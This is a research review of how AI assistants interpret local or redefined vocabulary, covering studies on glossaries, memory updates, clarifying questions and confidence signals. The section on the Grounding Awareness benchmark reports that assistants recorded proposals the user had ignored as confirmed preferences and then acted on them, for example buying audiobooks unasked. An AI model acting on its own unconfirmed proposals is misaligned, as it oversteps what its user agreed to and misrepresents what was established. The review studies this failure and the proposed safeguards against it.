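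The researchers also ran a larger test with 302 cases from five employees of a large company. In 210 of them, the employee later filed an opportunity, and the researchers removed that step from the log to see whether a model would suggest it. Opus 4.6 suggested it in 20 of the 210 cases by itself and in 130 with X-SYNTH. GPT-4o-mini, a much smaller model, suggested it in none by itself and in 120 with X-SYNTH.

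Raghavan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to company vocabulary, but they did not count how many failures involved an unknown term. X-SYNTH also filtered the records and combined evidence from several days, and either step could explain a large part of the gain. The paper gives 90.5% as the share of the unaided model's suggestions that were false, but its table lists 20 true and 50 false suggestions, which makes the share 71%. Raghavan and colleagues also did not test a model given a one-line glossary entry for FZ. If that worked as well, a company could solve the vocabulary problem without recording everything its sellers do on screen.

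### Whether standard terms need definitions too

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* challenges the assumption that only private conventions need explaining, and that models already understand a profession's standard vocabulary because they have read so much text that uses it. The researchers took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a qualifying phrase or replacing important words. For example, the standard defines "standby redundancy" as the use of spare elements that stay inoperative until a failure occurs "in a primary element", and the false version left out those last four words.

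Six model configurations judged whether the definitions were correct. Five of them tended to reject definitions whether true or false, accepting only 16% to 38% of the true ones and rejecting 90% to 96% of the false ones. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 75% of the true definitions and rejected 63% of the false ones. The researchers conclude that people who use models for technical work should define important terms explicitly, even standard ones.

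That advice is easy to follow, but the study supports it only indirectly. Judging the exact wording of a definition is a different task from using the word properly. The researchers checked by hand a sample of the true definitions that GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected with its reasoning switched on. In 62% of these cases, the model's criticism was accurate but its standard was too strict. The published prompt also has a slot for the definition but no separate one for the term, so it may not always have made clear which term was being defined. The researchers presume that supplying the right definition would improve performance, but they did not test this on any task.

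In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 accepted a shortened definition of standby redundancy that left out the primary element, but its explanation put that element back in. The model had filled the gap from what it already knew. This will usually give the right meaning for a standard term, but for a local term it would probably give the default sense, so a glossary entry needs to spell out how the local sense differs. For example, "Qualified opportunity: a sales lead that meets our criteria" would leave a model to guess the criteria.

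### Knowing what to define

The harder problem is realising that a term needs defining. People who use a local sense every day have little reason to think of it as local. A new employee might ask what "active customer" means and prompt a colleague to write down a definition, but an assistant that answers fluently in the default sense gives nobody a reason to do so.

In the semantic-layer benchmark, nearly a third of answers were still wrong with the document, and many of these errors involved calculations the analyst had not covered. Rumiantsau and Fokeev suggest extending the document. But a team first has to find the wrong answers, and many wrong answers look like ordinary results.

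A written definition may also fail to reach the model, as usually happened with the retrieval systems that Wu and Xiao tested on contracts. Supplying the definition directly fixed only about half of the errors. They advise storing each definition with its source, its scope, and links to any clauses or exhibits it mentions. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* proposes letting reviewers challenge obsolete entries and recording which version of the glossary each decision used, so that people could find the decisions affected by a correction.

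### When a definition changes

Changing a definition can leave an assistant with outdated conclusions. Suppose a user defines "important contacts" as people they have met at least five times in the past two months, and the assistant works out from the calendar that these are Ana, Ben and Chloé. If the user raises the threshold to eight, the stored list may be wrong even though the calendar hasn't changed. The assistant has to detect this and update the list.

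In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that separates these two steps, which they call *detection* and *repair*. They invented a set of people and generated a year of emails, calendar entries and other records for each. For each person, an assistant's memory held 48 items, six of which depended on personal definitions such as "close friends" or "active projects". A program calculated the correct values, so no model had to judge the answers.

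The share of changed items that a memory gets right afterwards, which they call *Update*, is

Update = (1 − *m*) × *r* + *m* × *a*

Here *m* is the share of changes the memory missed, *r* is the share it got right after detecting a change and working out a new value, and *a* is the share it got right among the changes it missed.

One memory never checked whether its items were out of date, so *m* was 1. After a redefinition, it was right on 7.5% of the changed items that depended on definitions. Two other memories detected nearly every change. The one that used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to recalculate the values was right on 6.7%, and the one that used exact rules got all of them right. Detecting the new definition helped here only when the memory could also apply it correctly.

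None of the four small open models in the study got more than a quarter of these items right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 50% right when it saw a selection of the records and 92% when it saw all the relevant ones, but reading them all took up to 44,000 tokens per item. It took fewer tokens to have a model turn each definition into a short program and run that on the structured records. When the underlying records changed, programs written by Qwen3.5-9B were 57 percentage points more accurate on the definition items than answers the model worked out itself.

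The researchers also tested six existing memory systems on shorter histories. After a redefinition, these systems were right on 51% to 58% of all changed items, compared with 97% for the memory that recalculated exactly.

These tests made it easy to know which definition applied, because the researchers gave each memory notice that a definition had changed and every question named the version in force. In a real team, the meaning of "active project" can drift for months without anyone announcing it. Real definitions are also vaguer than a rule about the number of meetings, so there may be no exact way to calculate the answer.

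### Remembering what nobody agreed to

Memory can also hold a rule that the user never gave. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tests assistants for *Grounding Awareness*, the ability to distinguish an arrangement the user accepted from one the assistant merely proposed. In one scenario, a user mentions an invitation to a studio open house, and the assistant offers to accept it and to accept all future invitations whenever the calendar is free.

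In one version of the history, the user replies, "Perfect, make that the default going forward." In the matching version, the user ignores the offer and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later in both versions, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks on a free evening. The assistant should accept the invitation in the first version and ask the user in the second.

The benchmark has 160 scenarios, each with five versions of the history. In four of them, the user accepts the assistant's proposal, ignores it, limits it to certain cases, or revises it later. In the fifth, the assistant never makes the proposal. Each history has 18 sessions over several months.

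The main score, *Sensitivity*, is the share of matched pairs in which the assistant acts on the accepted proposal and asks about the ignored one. An assistant that always acts or always asks scores zero, and one that decided by coin toss would score about 0.25. Chen and colleagues combined four models with four memory systems, and the scores ranged from 0 to 0.23. The models scored 0.03 to 0.14 when given the full conversation history instead of a memory system. A second score measures whether the assistant keeps an accepted arrangement within the limits the user set, such as using video "for calls with Leah only". No combination scored above 0.43 on this measure.

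Systems lost the information at different points. Some left the user's reply out of their notes. Others stored the reply but did not retrieve it, perhaps because a short "yes, do that" shares few words with a later request. Even with the full history available, models often acted as though the user had agreed.

Some notes were false. In one case, the assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors, and the user responded by asking when their passport expired. The memory system recorded that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks", and all four models later bought one without checking. Chen and colleagues also tested two complete assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these assistants kept an ignored proposal in memory, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time.

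The view that the remedy is to supply more information faces a difficulty, because added information can make errors more common. Adding the text of past proposals to one memory system raised the rate at which Qwen3.8-Flash acted on ignored proposals from 26% to 53%. Also adding a note on whether the user had accepted each proposal brought the rate back down to 29%.

The scenarios concern standing arrangements, but a word's meaning could enter memory in the same way. Suppose an assistant writes, "I'll take 'the usual people' to mean the design team", and the user, in a hurry, moves on to something else. If the memory records this as the user's definition, the assistant's guess will look like a fact in every later session.

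Chen and colleagues propose adding a *Grounding Layer* to existing memory systems. It keeps a ledger of arrangements that records who proposed each one, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which part of the conversation supports it. Before the assistant takes an action with real consequences, the software checks the ledger and blocks anything that still needs the user's confirmation. A further check searches the original conversation for proposals or revisions the ledger may have missed.

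They tried this with two models and five ways of supplying the history. Sensitivity rose in all ten combinations, from a range of 0.06–0.21 to 0.36–0.56. The rate at which the assistants acted without permission fell from 22–57% to 8–13%. Some of the improvement came from the checks rather than the ledger. With one memory system, a version that had the same rules and access to the conversation but no ledger scored 0.27 with DeepSeek-Flash, while the full system scored 0.44. With Qwen3.8-Flash, the scores were 0.36 and 0.41, a difference that could be due to chance.

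All the models in the study were small or inexpensive versions, and stronger ones may do better. A more lasting difficulty is that real users seldom accept or ignore a proposal as clearly as users in the benchmark do. Chen and colleagues examined 395 proposals that assistants made in real conversations. Users explicitly accepted 7% of them without conditions, did not respond to 24%, and went along with 41% without saying they agreed. If the ledger counts going along as agreement, it will record some rules users never meant to set, but if it doesn't, the assistant will often have to ask.

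## The view that an assistant should infer the meaning and ask only when it pays

Nobody writes definitions for everything a user might leave unsaid. On the third view, an assistant should handle an unexplained word as a sensible new colleague would, by acting on its best estimate of the meaning unless a question is worth the interruption.

Listeners infer the meaning of most words without noticing. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, follow the philosopher Paul Grice in describing speakers as saying as little as they can and relying on the listener to fill the gaps. A user who says "Move Phoenix to next week" leaves out not only what "Phoenix" means but also which day to choose, whether to keep the same time, and whether to tell the other people invited. A colleague would guess most of this and usually get it right.

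An assistant that asked about every gap in a request would take more of the user's time than it saved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user makes 20 requests a day and the assistant asks three questions about each. At a minute per question, that takes an hour a day. If one request in a hundred contains a word the assistant would misread, and each misreading wastes ten minutes, the questions save an average of two minutes a day. Misreadings would have to be 30 times as common, or waste 30 times as much time each, for the questions to save as much time as they take.

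Defenders of the conversational view could accept this arithmetic, since Clark and Schaefer's grounding criterion requires only enough understanding for the current purpose. But they would have the assistant look for evidence from the user that it has understood enough, whereas on this view it relies mainly on its own estimate.

### Estimating which sense the user means

The assistant can estimate how probable each sense is with Bayes' rule, as in Abbaschian's model of misunderstanding. It multiplies the sense's *prior*, its probability before the user wrote anything, by its *likelihood*, the probability that someone who meant that sense would use these words.

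Suppose the assistant knows that this company names projects after cities, so it gives "Phoenix" a prior of 0.9 for the city and 0.1 for a project. People who want to change a trip usually mention the flight or the hotel, so the likelihood of this wording is only 0.2 if the user means the city. People who work on a project tend to use its bare name, so the likelihood is 0.8 if the user means the project. The products are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the city and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the project. The probability that the user means the project is therefore 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31.

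The wording has tripled the probability that the user means the project, but the city is still more than twice as likely. An assistant that always acted on the most probable sense would move the trip.

More evidence can reverse the result. Suppose the user asked earlier in the day, "Who else is on Phoenix?", and that a user is 25 times as likely to ask this when "Phoenix" means the project as when it means the city. The odds of the project to the city were 1 to 9. The earlier question raises them to 25 to 9, and the wording of the request raises them to 100 to 9, so the probability that the user means the project is now about 0.92. The assistant can reach this conclusion without asking the user or being given a definition, provided that the earlier message is in its context window and it considers the project as a possible meaning.

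### Learning how one person uses words

The likelihoods above depend on what a speaker would have said if they had meant something else. The *Rational Speech Acts* framework, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, makes this reasoning explicit. Suppose a speaker has one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, and says "blue". The word fits both blue objects equally well, but the listener favors the square because a speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "circle", which fits only that object, and no single word fits only the blue square. In the simplest version of the model, the listener gives the blue square a probability of 0.6.

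This basic version assumes that both people use the same dictionary, which is exactly what fails with a local sense. Leon Bergen, Roger Levy and Goodman developed a version with *lexical uncertainty*, in which the listener is also unsure what the speaker's words mean. The listener considers several possible lexicons, works out what a speaker with each one would say, and averages the results:

L(m | u) ∝ p(m) × Σ p(ℓ) × S(u | m, ℓ)

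Here *m* is the intended meaning, *ℓ* is a possible lexicon, and S(u | m, ℓ) is the chance that a speaker with that lexicon would say *u* to convey *m*. The sum runs over all the lexicons the listener considers. For example, "Phoenix" may name only a city in one lexicon and also a project in another. Each message provides evidence about both the user's vocabulary and the request, and the assistant can use what it learns about the vocabulary to interpret the next request.

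Robert Hawkins and colleagues built on this idea in a 2023 paper on how conventions form. In their model, a listener has separate beliefs about each partner's lexicon and about the wider community's. What one partner says quickly changes the listener's beliefs about that partner, but only slowly changes those about the community. If several partners use a word the same way, the listener comes to expect that use from strangers too. An assistant built like this would treat "Phoenix" as one user's habit after the first conversation. Once several colleagues had used it for the project, the assistant would expect the same from a new member of the team. The model fits how people behave in tangram games. When they change partners, they make their descriptions longer again, but not as long as the ones they started with.

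These models describe ideal listeners, but an assistant may use its evidence about a user badly. Feng and colleagues tested how assistants handle stored preferences that may be irrelevant to a request. In one of their examples, a user asks for audio to help them sleep, and the memory system retrieves their preference for music with a strong rhythm. The correct inference has the form of Bayes' rule above, with the stored preferences as part of the context, and it rules out energetic music because someone who wanted that wouldn't have asked for help with sleep.

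Feng and colleagues compiled 953 test cases, each labelled by whether the preference should determine the answer, contribute to it, or play no part. They told the models to judge whether each preference applied. When it should have played no part, people recognised this 86% of the time, while the four models did so 6% to 38% of the time, with GPT-5 at 12%. The smallest model scored lowest, so the pattern Feng and colleagues describe, in which more capable models do worse, holds only among the three larger ones. Accuracy rose by about 35% when the researchers had models reason about why a user with a given intention would phrase the request that way.

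None of the four models is recent, so the scores may no longer be typical. The problem they illustrate still matters for interpreting words. An assistant whose memory lists Phoenix as a project could make the reverse of the mistake in the original example, moving the project's review when the user meant the trip.

### When a question is worth its cost

Whether the assistant should ask depends on the *value of information*, which is how much better it can expect to do by asking first instead of acting now. The project's probability of 0.31 isn't enough to determine that. If the user's answer would settle the meaning, the assistant can compare the expected harm of acting on the city reading, which is 0.31 times the harm of a mistake, with the harm of interrupting the user.

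Suppose that a question takes one minute of the user's time. If a mistake wastes ten minutes, acting without asking wastes about 3.1 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. If a mistake wastes two minutes, acting wastes about 0.6 minutes on average, so the assistant should go ahead. The break-even point is a mistake that wastes 3.25 minutes. A mistake might waste only two minutes if the user sees it at once and can undo it, so a reply that names the trip to Arizona makes it more reasonable to act without asking. The same mistake wastes more time after a bare "Done" because the user finds out later.

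Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to ask. If the user had said "Draft a note telling Dana that Phoenix has moved to next week", the assistant could write the same note whatever "Phoenix" meant. Asking which meaning was right would resolve the uncertainty but wouldn't improve the note.

Apart from the burden of asking, the value of information can't be negative for an ideal reasoner with a fixed set of possible actions, because the reasoner can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. That burden is therefore its only reason not to ask. An actual assistant also has to estimate how serious a mistake would be for this user, and it may not know that the Thursday review is with an important client.

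### A sense that is not on the list

In the example so far, the assistant had already thought of the project. If it hasn't, the city is the only sense on its list and has a probability of 1. The expected harm of a mistake is then zero, however serious the real consequences would be, so the calculation can't give it a reason to ask. This is the view's most serious weakness for words with a local sense, because the user and the assistant are most at risk when the assistant hasn't thought of that sense.

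One remedy is to reserve some probability for a sense the assistant hasn't thought of. Suppose it gives the city 0.98 and an unlisted sense 0.02, with the same likelihoods as before. The products are 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.196 for the city and 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 for the unlisted sense, so the unlisted sense has a probability of 0.016 / 0.212, or about 0.075. If a mistake wastes ten minutes, assuming the user means the city wastes about 0.75 minutes on average, which is less than the one minute a question takes. The table compares the three cases.

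| What the assistant considers | Chance that the city reading is wrong | If a mistake costs 10 minutes | A question pays if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| City (0.9) and project (0.1) | 0.31 | Ask | 3.25 minutes |
| City (0.98) and an unlisted sense (0.02) | 0.075 | Act | about 13 minutes |
| City only | 0 | Act | no amount |

A reserve would make the assistant ask before rebooking an expensive flight, but it would miss most everyday errors. The example's likelihood of 0.8 is also a generous guess, because the assistant can't really estimate how well a sentence fits a meaning it hasn't thought of. With a likelihood of 0.2, the same as for the city, the probability of the unlisted sense would stay at 0.02, and asking would be worthwhile only if a mistake wasted more than 50 minutes.

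Raising the reserve for every word would bring back the constant questions. Even at 0.02, a request with ten words that could each have a local sense has an 18% chance of containing at least one word used in that sense, if the chances are independent. The assistant needs a larger reserve for some words than for others, so it needs some sign of which words to doubt. Finding out whether a model's confidence provides that sign requires experiments. The assistant also has to ask a question that lets the user correct a mistaken sense, such as "Do you mean your trip to Arizona?" rather than "Which trip to Phoenix?", which assumes that Phoenix is the city.

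### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turned this kind of calculation into a working method called REVOIR. It needs no extra training, because a language model supplies the numbers as it goes. In the researchers' test on ambiguous questions, each turn works as follows:

1. The model proposes five interpretations of the request and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The software scales the scores so that they add up to 1.
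2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each interpretation. The weighted average estimates the value of answering now.
3. The model drafts five possible questions. For each question and each interpretation, it imagines the user's reply, updates the scores and drafts a new answer.
4. The software subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the reply, and takes the best question's average result as the value of asking. It asks only if this is higher than the value of answering now.

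The user can set the penalty for long messages by giving the number of words they are willing to read and write per message. Messages within this limit have no penalty, and the penalty rises steadily as messages go further over it.

REVOIR also allows for the possibility that the user will correct a wrong answer. The correction would provide information about what the user meant, so the assistant may not need to ask first. The method estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of the most likely interpretation. With the Phoenix figures, this would be 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If the assistant were certain of a wrong interpretation, the estimate would be 0.

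The ambiguous questions came from CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 questions with more than one valid reading. One is about who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film versions. A second language model, given the intended reading, simulated the user, and a judge model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The most detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. In the table, a clarification is a question from the assistant or a correction from the user.

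| Method | Score without corrections | Questions | Score with corrections | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Model decides for itself when to ask | 0.541 | 3.8 | 0.568 | 5.1 |
| Ask to reduce uncertainty (best budget) | 0.540 | 5.3 | 0.577 | 6.9 |
| REVOIR (smallest budget) | 0.537 | 1.9 | 0.564 | 2.2 |
| REVOIR (best budget) | 0.553 | 5.6 | 0.569 | 3.6 |

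The methods that ask questions have similar scores, and REVOIR's isn't always the highest. One method that generated 20 attempts and took a vote scored 0.564 without corrections, though it used more than three times as many tokens as the version of REVOIR that used the most. A model that had seen the right answer and reworded it scored only 0.619. REVOIR's clearest advantage is that it gets similar scores with fewer interruptions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that it needed fewer clarifications in total when the user could make corrections, except at the smallest budget, where the total rose from 1.9 to 2.2.

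With GPT-5.4-mini, a more recent model, REVOIR scored higher than versions that left the model to reason for itself about whether to ask. Those versions asked few questions, and generally asked fewer when the researchers set them to reason for longer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning went into composing a better answer rather than considering whether to ask.

With some reasoning switched on, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. The model tended to answer several readings of a question at once, for example by listing the actors from five productions of *Miracle on 34th Street*. This helped its score because the judge did not penalise long answers. Covering every reading is sensible for a question about films, but an assistant told to "Move Phoenix" can't move everything that "Phoenix" might mean.

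The other test, ADAPT, was closer to acting on a user's behalf. An assistant in a simulated kitchen had to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Without examples from other users, REVOIR satisfied about half of these preferences, nearly as many as an assistant that always asked, with about one-eleventh as many questions. With examples from other users, it satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it had not seen, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask. It satisfied 59% for users who were among the examples. The researchers had set a very low penalty for asking questions in this test, so REVOIR asked few because it estimated that more would not help.

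Both tests used simulated users, so it is uncertain how well this would work with real people. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave nine people from their university a sample of the conversations, along with the intended readings, and asked whether each final answer would have satisfied them. After the researchers dropped one set of responses, the human verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 conversations. In most of the other cases, the simulated user rejected an answer that people accepted. Six of those answers looked satisfactory but conflicted with the intended reading, and people accepted them even though they had that reading in front of them. The participants were playing a part and had little at stake, but the result is a reason not to rely on users to correct misunderstandings.

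The tests also barely address unlisted senses. REVOIR's five weights add up to 1, so an interpretation that the model doesn't propose gets no weight. The model can propose new ones after each message, so a correction could bring in the project, but only after the mistake. In CondAmbigQA the alternative readings came from Wikipedia, so a model had a fair chance of proposing them, but it would have no such chance with a project name that appears only in one team's messages. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also acknowledge that REVOIR looks only one step ahead and can't yet freely alternate between asking questions and taking actions.

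### What developers want their models to do

The main developers want their models to infer what users mean and to ask when a wrong assumption would matter. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). To prevent this, the assistant should identify the steps that depend on a guess about what the user wants, and ask about them "as appropriate". This resembles value-of-information reasoning, in which a question helps only if the answer could change what the assistant does. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves the model to weigh the inconvenience of asking against the risk of a wrong guess.

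OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend. The new material therefore puts more weight on inference, but Feng and colleagues' results show how a stored memory can mislead a model. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to its predecessor in both philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach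 a model what to do in difficult cases. The choice between asking and acting is often one of those cases.

In *Claude's constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants its model to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to pay attention to underlying goals and unstated standards. It advises special caution before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for a person's confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. The company acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document. Both companies' guidance describes their aims but doesn't show how often their models ask when they should.

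### When choosing a meaning does harm

So far, the only harm considered from choosing a meaning without asking is that the choice may be wrong. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that choosing can do harm even when no reading is wrong. They define *ambiguity collapse* as a model settling on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally have decided what it means.

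In one of their examples, a manager gives a model a stack of CVs and asks which candidate is the most "qualified". The word could refer to productivity, leadership or teamwork. The model may choose a standard itself and name a candidate, and the manager may take the answer for an objective assessment. The manager then overlooks the other standards and misses the chance to think about which one the job calls for.

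In another example, Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute over whether the word covered installing an in-ground trampoline. The answer was yes for some prompts and no for others, each time with a tidy explanation. The inconsistency worries Gur-Arieh and colleagues less than the assumption that there was one correct answer. A judge would normally compare several definitions and give public reasons for choosing one, and others could then challenge those reasons.

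People settle ambiguous words all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think that models differ because so many people put their questions to the same few systems, users often treat the output as final, and no procedure exists for appealing against it. If a model labels thousands of posts as "toxic" for a research project, its interpretation of the word also becomes part of the data, and later researchers may treat the labels as fact.

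The Bayesian account assumes that the user already has one of the word's senses in mind, and REVOIR likewise assumes an intent that exists before the conversation starts. A manager who has never thought about what "qualified" should mean has no such intent for the assistant to infer. A question might be valuable because it makes the manager decide, which is closer to Larsson and Myrendal's word meaning negotiation than to inferring an existing intent.

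A defender of inference can reply that the objection doesn't apply to most local senses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues exclude terms that have one clearly correct sense in context. "Phoenix" is such a term, because the user means the project, and so is "qualified opportunity" where the firm has a written rule for it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also accept that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful, and that a choice is a concern only if it leads to one of the harms they describe. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often those harms occur.

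The defender can add that the assistant could weigh these harms too when it decides whether to ask. That works for the manager, who may gain enough from thinking about the job to justify the time a question takes. It works less well when the harm falls on other people. If a thousand managers each save a minute because the assistant doesn't ask, each may be satisfied, even though the same unexamined idea of "qualified" has shaped a thousand appointments. An assistant that weighs only its own user's time will leave out this combined effect.

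A third response is that the assistant may infer a meaning but should not do so silently. It can choose a reading and state it, as in "I ranked the candidates by years of relevant experience". The February 2025 version of the Model Spec already contained such a guideline, which Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." A stated assumption takes the user a few seconds to read and needs no reply. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would go further and have an assistant show several interpretations side by side and briefly explain where their results differ. This seems worth the extra reading when the user is deciding whom to hire, but probably not when they are changing a calendar.

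An assistant can state an assumption only if some part of the system detects that it has made one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation method that automatically looks for signs of an assumption. The model judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy, and if the verdicts differ, the system sends the post to a person, since the policy may need clarifying. This method could reveal that "qualified" has no settled meaning, but it would miss the ambiguity in "Phoenix" if the model read it as the city every time.

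## Does a model give any sign that it has misread a word?

If a model's confidence dropped whenever it read a local word in its default sense, an assistant could look up a definition or ask the user only when its confidence was low. That would strengthen the third view where the assistant hasn't thought of the local sense, and it would weaken the case for writing definitions in advance. But if the assistant is as confident when it misreads "Phoenix" as when it reads it correctly, it can't use its confidence to tell which requests need a definition.

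### Questions with the definition left out

Wu and Xiao tested this with multiple-choice questions about terms that a source defines in its own way. Models answered each question twice, first with only a passage that used the term and then with a definition added.

For one set of questions, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Before generating any text, they decided whether each term would be a common word with a new meaning, an invented word, or a word with its usual meaning. The other sets drew on CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts, on the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, and on the documentation of a decentralised exchange, where people trade cryptocurrencies without a central operator.

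One example question uses the clause on reporting unauthorised use from the distribution agreement that limits "Trademarks" to the names in an exhibit. It asks whether the distributor must report another company's confusingly similar name that isn't in the exhibit. If "Trademarks" has its ordinary meaning, the distributor seems to have to report it. GPT-5.6-terra, a 2026 model from OpenAI, answered incorrectly when given the clause alone, but correctly when also given the definition, which limits the duty to the listed names. The only hint of a definition in the clause is the capital letter, which a contract lawyer would recognise as the mark of a defined term.

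Two models answered the questions on the invented vocabularies: GPT-6-astra, also from OpenAI, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The table shows how often each model was wrong when it wasn't given the definition.

| Type of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
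| Word used in its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Both models did worst on the words that looked familiar. Rarity can't explain this, because the invented words were the rarest of all. A model can infer an invented word's meaning only from the passage, which is often enough. When a word looks familiar, the model also has a default sense for it, which can outweigh what the passage suggests.

The gap may be smaller than the table suggests. The table covers 456 questions. On a larger set of 761, DeepSeek V4 Flash was wrong on 36% of the questions about redefined words, still well above its 25% for invented words.

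Results on real material are less clear. Wu and Xiao estimate that GPT-5.6-terra would get about 13% of their 6,529 contract questions wrong without the definition. On Reddit, GPT-6-astra was wrong about as often on questions about the community's glossary terms (14.8%) as on those about ordinary words (14.3%). It may have learned the glossary terms from public posts, which it couldn't have done with a private project name. The newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did worse on glossary terms, with 34% wrong against 24% for ordinary words.

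The answer keys limit what we can conclude from the real material. Models drafted the keys, and Wu and Xiao had two other models check 20 questions from each set against the source. Both checkers supported the key on 18 of the questions about invented vocabularies and 13 of those about contracts, but on only 3 from Reddit and 5 from the exchange, so Wu and Xiao treat the last two sets as exploratory. One of the two researchers also reviewed 27 questions, mostly chosen because the checkers disagreed, and found 14 invalid or poorly supported. Removing those 14 barely changed the results, but most of the other keys remain unchecked.

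The multiple-choice format matters more for detecting warning signs, because a model that has to choose one of four options can't reply that the answer depends on how the contract defines "Trademarks". Some of these models might have said so in a free-form answer.

### A plausible reading of a real message

*Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* describes a case in which a model could answer freely. A user on the chat platform Discord asked, "How much djs left?", meaning David Jones, an Australian department store. The model took "djs" for a misspelling or an abbreviation to do with discounts. Unlike "Phoenix", "djs" isn't an everyday word, so there was good reason to treat it as unknown, but the model still produced a plausible reading.

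The researchers chose 100 messages that looked hard to interpret. They compared the readings of two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, with reference readings that three graduate students had agreed on and a security expert had reviewed. The larger model matched the reference on 37 messages when it saw only the message, and on 58 when it also saw the 20 messages on either side. These figures don't measure how often models misread ordinary chat, because the researchers picked difficult cases.

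The study also didn't measure the models' confidence, since they were prompted only for an interpretation. The students rated their confidence after searching the full channel history and the web. Their ratings averaged 78.5 out of 100 when their interpretation matched the reference and 75.8 when it was wrong. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether they were right too, at least on messages from communities they didn't belong to.

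### Errors that repeat

One common check is to ask a model the same question several times. Models normally choose their words with some randomness, so a model that is guessing should give different answers. Wu and Xiao call an error *stable* when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

DeepSeek V4 Flash answered the 761 questions on the invented vocabularies once, always taking the most probable option, and got 229 wrong. It then answered each question ten more times with randomness switched on. In 93 of the 229 cases (41%), all ten new answers repeated the mistake. A majority vote among the ten still left 142 wrong.

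Errors on redefined common words were the most persistent. For 44% of these errors, all ten answers repeated the mistake, and 65% remained after the vote, compared with 43% for words used in their usual meaning. An assistant that looked up a redefined word only when its ten answers differed would have missed at least 74 of the 168 errors.

Voting may help even less than these figures suggest. It corrected 87 errors, but in 61 of those cases all ten new answers were right. That is odd, because ten random draws should almost always include the model's most probable answer at least once. The first run may have differed from the later ones in some other way, in which case much of the improvement came from that difference rather than from voting.

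Stable errors also occur with ordinary facts. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on trivia and science questions. Errors that varied from one answer to the next became much rarer as the models got larger, but stable errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, and all nine are now old, so the results don't show whether the trend continues in larger or newer models.

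### Three warning signals

Repeated answers can still carry some information if right answers repeat even more reliably than wrong ones. Wu and Xiao therefore checked how well three signals separated DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors from its correct answers. *Disagreement* is how much the ten answers differ. *Stated confidence* is how sure the model reports being. The third signal is the *entropy* of the votes:

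H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of the ten answers that gave a particular option, and the sum runs over every option given at least once. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0. If "Phoenix" means the city in seven answers and a project in three, the entropy is 0.88.

*AUROC* is a standard measure of such signals. It is the chance that a signal gives a stronger warning for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one. A perfect signal scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Disagreement and entropy ranked the answers identically here, so they share a row.

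| Signal | Redefined common words | Invented words | Usual-meaning words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement or entropy | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

On redefined common words, neither figure is clearly different from chance. Stated confidence was most useful on invented words. This fits the distinction between not understanding a word and misunderstanding it, since the model seems to become less confident when a word is strange, but not when a familiar word has a new meaning.

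This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it comes from only 69 errors by one inexpensive model. Wu and Xiao don't report the same signals for GPT-6-astra, whose assessments of its own answers might be more accurate.

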